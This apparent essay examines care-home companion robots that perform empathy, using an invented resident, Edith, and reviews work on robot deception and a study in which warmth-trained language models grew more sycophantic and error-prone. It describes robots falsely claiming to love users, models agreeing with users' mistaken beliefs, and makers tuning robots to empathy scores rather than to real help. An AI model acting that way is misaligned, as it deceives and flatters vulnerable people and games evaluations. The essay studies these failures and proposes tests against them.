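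Averaging over many residents makes a robot's rating more precise, but most homes have too few residents to make it precise enough. With 30 residents and a standard deviation of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average extends about 7.5 points either way. A robot that averages 63 could have a true average between 55.5 and 70.5. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 170 residents. To detect a 5-point difference between two robots with 80 per cent power, a buyer would need about 250 people to rate each one.

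A precise average can also mislead. If 24 residents give a robot 80 and 6 give it 20, the average is 68 and the robot passes. Before buying it, the home should ask those six residents what the robot did to them.

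## Performed empathy: deception, dependence and behaviour aimed at the test

A company can raise its robot's perceived-empathy score by having the robot tell users that it loves them. If the robot says this without understanding users or acting to help them, its empathy is only performed. The robot may mislead people about what it feels or make them dependent on it, and its makers may work on the score and neglect the person. These problems can occur separately. A robot that never claims to have feelings can still become a lonely man's only company, and one that nobody grows attached to may still have behaviour designed around a questionnaire.

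The arguments are easier to compare when applied to an invented resident, Edith, who is 84, has moderate dementia and lives in a care home with a talking companion robot. She knows that it is a machine. Every evening it says "I love our time together", and she tells the staff that it loves her. She has slept better since it came. Her son used to visit every week but now comes every third week.

### The charge of deception

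*In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) makes the best-known case against robots like Edith's. It argues that robots cannot love anyone, because real concern depends on sharing human frailties such as grief and mortality. Someone who feels loved by a robot must therefore be mistaken, consciously or not, and any benefit of feeling loved depends on that mistake.

They give two reasons why the mistake is bad for her. The first is that "we have a duty to see the world as it is", although they consider failing in this duty minor. The more important reason is that people want to be loved, not merely to believe they are, which is why most would refuse to live in a machine that fed them pleasant illusions. Anyone who gives Edith the robot to make her believe she is loved is manipulating her, even if the aim is her happiness. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, restates the argument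 in terms of welfare. He considers parts of welfare objective, so a contented resident can still be badly off.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the benefit depends on a false belief. Much of PARO's benefit in Wendy Moyle's trial may have come from having something soft to hold, which requires no false belief. Edith may sleep better because a familiar voice marks the end of her day. The home could test this by keeping the evening routine but dropping the word "love". If she sleeps just as well, the robot didn't need to use the word. If she sleeps worse, Sparrow and Sparrow may be right that the benefit depended on a false belief.

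Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, is more concerned that robots can neither understand nor return people's feelings. In *Diary* (2006), she describes a nursing-home resident near Boston whose son had broken off contact. The woman decided that PARO was sad too, stroked it and told it that life was hard. Turkle comments that "Paro understood nothing". Mockingbird's *Another Friday Sherry Turkle Ticker* (2013) quotes her on another resident, Miriam, whose nurses and attendants were happy for her to confide in the machine. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), Turkle adds that a person who disappoints us could at least have returned our feelings, but a robot could not.

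If Edith tells the robot that she is afraid of dying, no person has heard her. This is a loss even if she enjoys the conversation. The robot can help by asking whether she would like to talk to a carer about it, and the home can make sure that one comes.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, make the charge of deception easier to test. They argue that deception requires a false belief but no intention to create one. Some people with dementia believe a therapeutic doll is a real baby and give up their beds for it, although the toymaker never meant to fool them. Sharkey and Sharkey judge whether a deception is wrong by the harm it does. A person may neglect friends for the robot, worry about it, confide secrets to it or follow its bad advice, and relatives may visit less because they think the robot meets the person's needs.

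By this standard, the robot deceives Edith, and the most worrying evidence that the deception is harmful is that her son visits less often. The home would still have to find out why, since he may have changed jobs.

Sharkey and Sharkey also describe the opposing view of Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who hold that a robot deceives only if its designers intentionally mislead people into thinking that it is a real human or animal. Edith does not think the robot is either, so on this view she is not deceived. Sorell and Draper also hold that deception in robotics is wrong only when it manipulates someone to serve the deceiver's interests. A company that scripts "I love you" to keep a subscription going has such an interest, so their view may not excuse it.

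### Danaher's three kinds

John Danaher replies that critics confuse different kinds of deception. The table applies the distinction he draws in *Robot Betrayal* to Edith.

| Kind of deception | What Edith's robot might do | Danaher's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| External state: misleads about the world | Say that her son is coming tomorrow when he is not | Judge it as if a human had said it |
| Superficial state: signals a feeling or ability the robot lacks | Say that it loves her | Usually not deception at all |
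| Hidden state: conceals an ability the robot has | Turn its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording | The most serious kind, a form of betrayal |

Danaher defends the loving robot by appealing to what he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can inspect another person's feelings, so Edith had to judge her husband's love by how he behaved. Danaher argues that if a robot's behaviour is equally consistent and complete, she is entitled to treat its affection as genuine, and its lack of a biological brain does not override that evidence. His claim is about evidence and leaves open what feelings are.

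Edith's robot would do badly on this test. It tells her it loves her but keeps talking when she winces, and it tells every other resident on the corridor that it loves them too. Danaher allows that a robot whose actions contradict its affectionate signals may be a "false friend".

A husband's loving words are evidence of his feelings partly because nobody wrote them for him. A robot that a company has trained to sound loving will say loving words whether or not it feels anything, so they give Edith very little evidence that it does. What the robot does for her is better evidence of whether she can rely on it, and an assessor can check this without settling whether it has feelings.

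Ordinary people seem to share only part of Danaher's ranking. Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie* reports an experiment in which participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot with an undisclosed camera, as Danaher would expect. But they disapproved more of a robot that pretended to feel pain than of one that lied to a patient. Many justified the lie as protecting the patient. This doesn't refute Danaher, but a company should not assume that users will forgive feigned feelings.

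### Coeckelbergh's doubts

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh divides the charge into three claims in *Are emotional robots deceptive*, a paper he wrote for a 2011 journal issue, and doubts each of them:

- The robot intends to deceive. It has no intentions, he replies, and its designers usually want smooth communication. Deceiving someone for her own good can also be acceptable, as when adults show children films with talking rabbits.
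- Its emotions are unreal. This may be true if "real" means biological, but he questions why that should matter to someone who enjoys the exchange. The idea that human emotions express a true inner self is itself a fairly recent Western belief.
- It pretends to be something it is not. He answers that a robot can appear as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and that neither appearance is obviously the true one.

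Coeckelbergh would judge a robot's emotional responses by whether they are appropriate to the situation. He also warns that philosophers who tell users their experience is an illusion may be as paternalistic as people who hand out robots for users' own good.

The warning has some force in Edith's case, because a visitor who insisted on correcting her every evening would upset her for little gain. But "appropriate" needs a definition before anyone can test it, and Coeckelbergh says that people must learn the criteria in each context. He also agrees with Sparrow and Sparrow that using a robot to reduce human contact is a moral problem, and he advises today's designers to avoid robots that prompt accusations of deception.

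Coeckelbergh's later paper, *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (2017), compares such machines with stage magic, in which the audience helps to create the illusion. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for people who know they are watching a trick, but not for people whose cognitive limitations prevent them from recognising it. Edith knew about machines all her working life and may enjoy the performance on good days, but she may believe it when she is having a bad day.

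### Comfort in dementia

Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, note that carers often use misdirection or white lies to make sure that a person gets necessary care, and ask whether robots should do the same. The alternatives can be worse. The Humanist's *Paro the Robotic Seal* quotes a care provider that uses PARO for agitation at night and for withdrawn residents, problems it had no easy way to solve. The article adds that the seal may reduce the use of psychotropic drugs.

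In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) argues that deception by a robot can be permissible, and sometimes called for, if it meets four criteria that he derives from an analysis of trust and autonomy. In a dissertation on deceiving patients, Rosalind Abdool would allow deception in rare cases where benefit is likely, harm is unlikely and no other plausible option exists. She also treats the patient's mental capacity and the risk of distrust as constraints.

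Edith's robot does not meet the requirement that there be no other option, because if she asks at bedtime whether it loves her, it could answer, "I'm a machine, so I don't have feelings, but I can stay with you while you settle. Shall I ask Anna to look in?" This offers her company and a visit from Anna without making a false claim. If that answer upset her, her carers could decide how to handle the question, as they would if she asked for her dead husband.

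Comfort is therefore a better reason for leaving some illusions alone than for creating them. A tactful silence can sometimes mislead as effectively as a lie, but it leaves the people who know Edith free to decide what to tell her. A robot scripted to declare love will also say it to residents who would have coped well with the truth.

### The same words with a different label

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the empathic replies, but the researchers told participants that either a human or an AI had written them, to test how much the perceived source matters. An earlier version, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, covered five of these preregistered experiments, with 3,471 participants. It lists the outcomes as perceived empathy, positive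 and negative emotions, and how supported people felt.

People rated the same kind of reply as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought it came from a human, according to the Hebrew University's summary (2025). Some would wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could answer at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection, even when AI communicates*. Participants felt less positive about a "human" reply when they suspected that an AI had helped write it.

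*AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review published in July, finds the same pattern in the wider literature. Text written by AI tends to score higher for empathy than text written by people, but labelling it as AI-written lowers the score, and people still prefer human empathy.

The label effect gives a maker judged on perceived empathy an incentive to make legally required disclosures as inconspicuous as possible. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns that openness about AI may reduce quality scores. Edith would probably rate the robot highly because she believes that it loves her, so a good score from the most confused residents may partly measure how well the illusion works. An assessor should record what each rater believed about the robot and report the scores separately for each belief.

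For *The Illusion of Empathy?* (2024), Cuadra and colleagues prompted conversational agents to show empathy while talking with, or about, people of 65 different identities. The agents passed judgement on some identities and encouraged others connected with harmful ideologies, including Nazism. They produced empathic language readily but were worse than humans at interpreting and exploring a person's experience. Current models are much stronger, so these results are weak evidence of how a 2026 robot would perform. They still show why a test should score exploration separately from sympathetic wording, which a robot can produce without understanding the person.

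### What warmth training does to accuracy

A robot's manner can also affect whether its answers are true. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five language models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

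The warm models made more errors on all four tasks. The largest rise was 8.6 percentage points, on medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise was 7.43 points. The gap grew when the researchers added a sad remark or a mistaken belief to the same questions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
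| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sad users therefore got the least reliable answers relative to the original models. A warm model would make about 12 more mistakes per 100 such questions. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response" and go along with the idea.

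Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also caused errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

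The models date from 2024, and companies may have better ways of combining warmth with accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of adding warmth reduces accuracy. They also note that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. Such messages are probably common in care homes, because a resident who asks whether she can take another tablet is often in pain or frightened.

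A buyer who ran only standard tests would miss the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. To find the problem, the buyer has to ask the robot the same factual question with and without expressing distress.

### Attachment and loss

Telling people that a robot is a machine may not stop them from becoming attached to it. In a 2001 study that Turkle describes, the developer of the humanoid robot Cog spent about half an hour showing each of 30 children how it worked. Within minutes, the children were competing for its attention again. In another study, children took home Furbies, owl-like toys that seem to learn English. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

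Adults form attachments too. Turkle met a 74-year-old nursing-home resident who said his robotic doll made him feel that somebody was watching over him. Cynthia Breazeal, who led the design of the robot Kismet and understood it better than almost anyone, felt a sharp sense of loss when she finished her doctorate and had to leave it at the laboratory.

Such attachments depend on companies staying in business. In December 2024, Embodied, the American maker of Moxie, a talking robot for children, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie relied on the company's servers, so parents had to prepare their children for the robot to stop talking. Embodied later released software that let owners with technical skills run the robot from a computer at home.

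Evidence about taking robots away from older people is scarce. Van Maris and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, had residents of two retirement villages meet a robot for eight teaching sessions, in which it behaved either emotionally or neutrally. Residents' attachment to the robot was low to medium, did not grow over time and did not depend on how the robot behaved. The researchers concluded that such users might not be distressed if someone removed the robot. This is reassuring about short programmes, but they did not study removal, and eight sessions are very different from several years of nightly company.

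A care home should plan for the loss of a robot before it arrives. The contract could require 90 days' notice of any shutdown and a basic mode that works without the company's servers. Staff could then reduce the robot's use gradually and have a person take its place when the resident relies on it most.

Attachment is not harmful in itself, and Edith may be better off for having something to look forward to. The more serious danger is that the robot replaces people. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Advanced Care & Aging* (2019) retells Turkle's story of Tim, who found it much easier to walk out of his mother's nursing home when she had PARO. The robot made him feel less guilty about leaving, even though it had not discouraged him from staying.

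Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports Turkle's broader fear that people will come to prefer companionship that demands nothing of them. The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness* (2026) suggests a better aim: using companion technology to keep people in touch with others. It describes a pilot in south-west England in which AI companions talk to older people waiting for a human befriender, while volunteers teach them to use the app. Such a scheme can be judged by whether these people eventually get a human befriender.

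### How a single score rewards display

Makers do not have to be cynical to end up with performed empathy. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its robot's manner and keeps the one with the highest perceived-empathy score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. How much more it helps people depends on *r*, the correlation between the score and actual help:

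*expected gain in help = r × 1.87 standard deviations.*

With a correlation of 0.2, the gain in help is only 0.37 standard deviations. With no correlation, the gain is zero, and the company will have selected only for how the robot sounds. The correlation could even be negative if the warmest version is also the most likely to agree with a resident's mistake about her tablets.

Display is also easier to improve. In *Watching AI Think*, a few sympathetic "thoughts" on a screen were enough to raise the score. Repairing an unreliable connection to the night carer's phone could matter far more to residents, but few of them would notice it when filling in a questionnaire after a pleasant chat. Training a model directly on users' ratings creates the same pressure to improve display. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a major AI provider reversed an update to its chatbot's personality because of concerns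 about flattery.

A buyer can weaken this incentive by setting separate minimums instead of averaging a robot's scores. The robot should have to meet a minimum for each of detecting distress, acting on it, getting help to the person and answering accurately, so that a charming manner cannot compensate for failing to deliver a message.

### Clauses that require more than display

The following clauses are meant to distinguish help from performed empathy. The numbers are illustrative, and a company that knew the tests could find a way around each clause.

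The robot must not say or imply that it loves, misses, worries or suffers. It need not correct a belief that the user has not asked about, unless the law requires disclosure. Testers can ask "Do you love me?" and "Did you miss me?" in several wordings, about 30 times each, and search the logs for unprompted claims of feeling. A company could still imply feeling through a sigh, a drooping head or a line such as "I care in my own way", so people also have to watch the trials and report what they think the robot feels. This clause is not enough by itself, because a robot could pass by telling a crying woman "I am a machine and cannot love you" and then falling silent.

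When the user shows distress, the robot must follow any expression of concern with a relevant act or offer within 10 seconds, such as stopping the task or offering to fetch someone. If it says "I'll tell Anna", it must send the message within 30 seconds. Testers can then use the robot's logs to check Danaher's demand for consistent behaviour. The user's signs of distress must trigger the duty, because if only the robot's sympathetic words did, the company could avoid it by making the robot say less. The company could also attach a token act to every phrase, such as playing the same song, so carers should judge a sample of the acts for relevance. The robot must also accept a user's wish simply to talk.

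Each time the robot requests help, the care home records when someone reached the resident and whether they resolved the problem. The percentage of requests that bring help is easy to manipulate. Suppose residents are distressed 100 times, the robot detects 85 of these episodes and help arrives in 80, or 94 per cent of those detected. If the company raises the alarm threshold so that the robot detects only 50 episodes and help arrives in 49, the rate rises to 98 per cent, although help arrives 31 fewer times. The denominator must therefore include episodes that auditors find independently. Staff can also tap "attended" without visiting the resident, so someone should sometimes ask residents whether anybody came.

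**Distress that is present or only mentioned.** Actors give the robot matched pairs of remarks. First, an actor holds her hip and says "My hip hurts and I'm miserable". Then she says cheerfully that a woman in last night's film had a sore hip and was miserable. Suppose the robot offers to call a carer in 50 of 60 trials with the first remark and 45 of 60 with the second. Its 83 per cent response rate to present distress looks good, but is only 8 percentage points above its rate for the film remark, so the robot is mostly reacting to words. Testers should add silent distress, and factual questions with and without sadness, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, because the correct answer about a tablet should not change when the user is crying.

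A company could learn the pattern and teach the robot to ignore any sentence about someone else. The robot would then miss a resident's distress about her sister's illness. Testers need to keep the pairs secret, replace them regularly and include cases where the user is distressed by another person's trouble. They should also compare the results with real episodes from the home, because actors only perform distress.

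**The robot must not discourage human contact.** It must not criticise the user's relatives, plead with her to stay or express sadness when she leaves. If she says that she won't bother her son today, it may offer to help her ring him, but it must accept a refusal. Actors playing residents can test how the robot responds in these situations. The care home can also compare how each resident's calls and visits change after the robot arrives with the change among similar residents who have no robot. A company could satisfy a rule about offering calls by suggesting them when nobody is likely to answer, or count automated greetings as contact, so the home should count only two-way conversations.

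Even an honest robot could pass all these tests while Edith's son stays away because she seems content. The care home has to notice his absence. It should ring him, and it must not cut the time its own staff spend with her.
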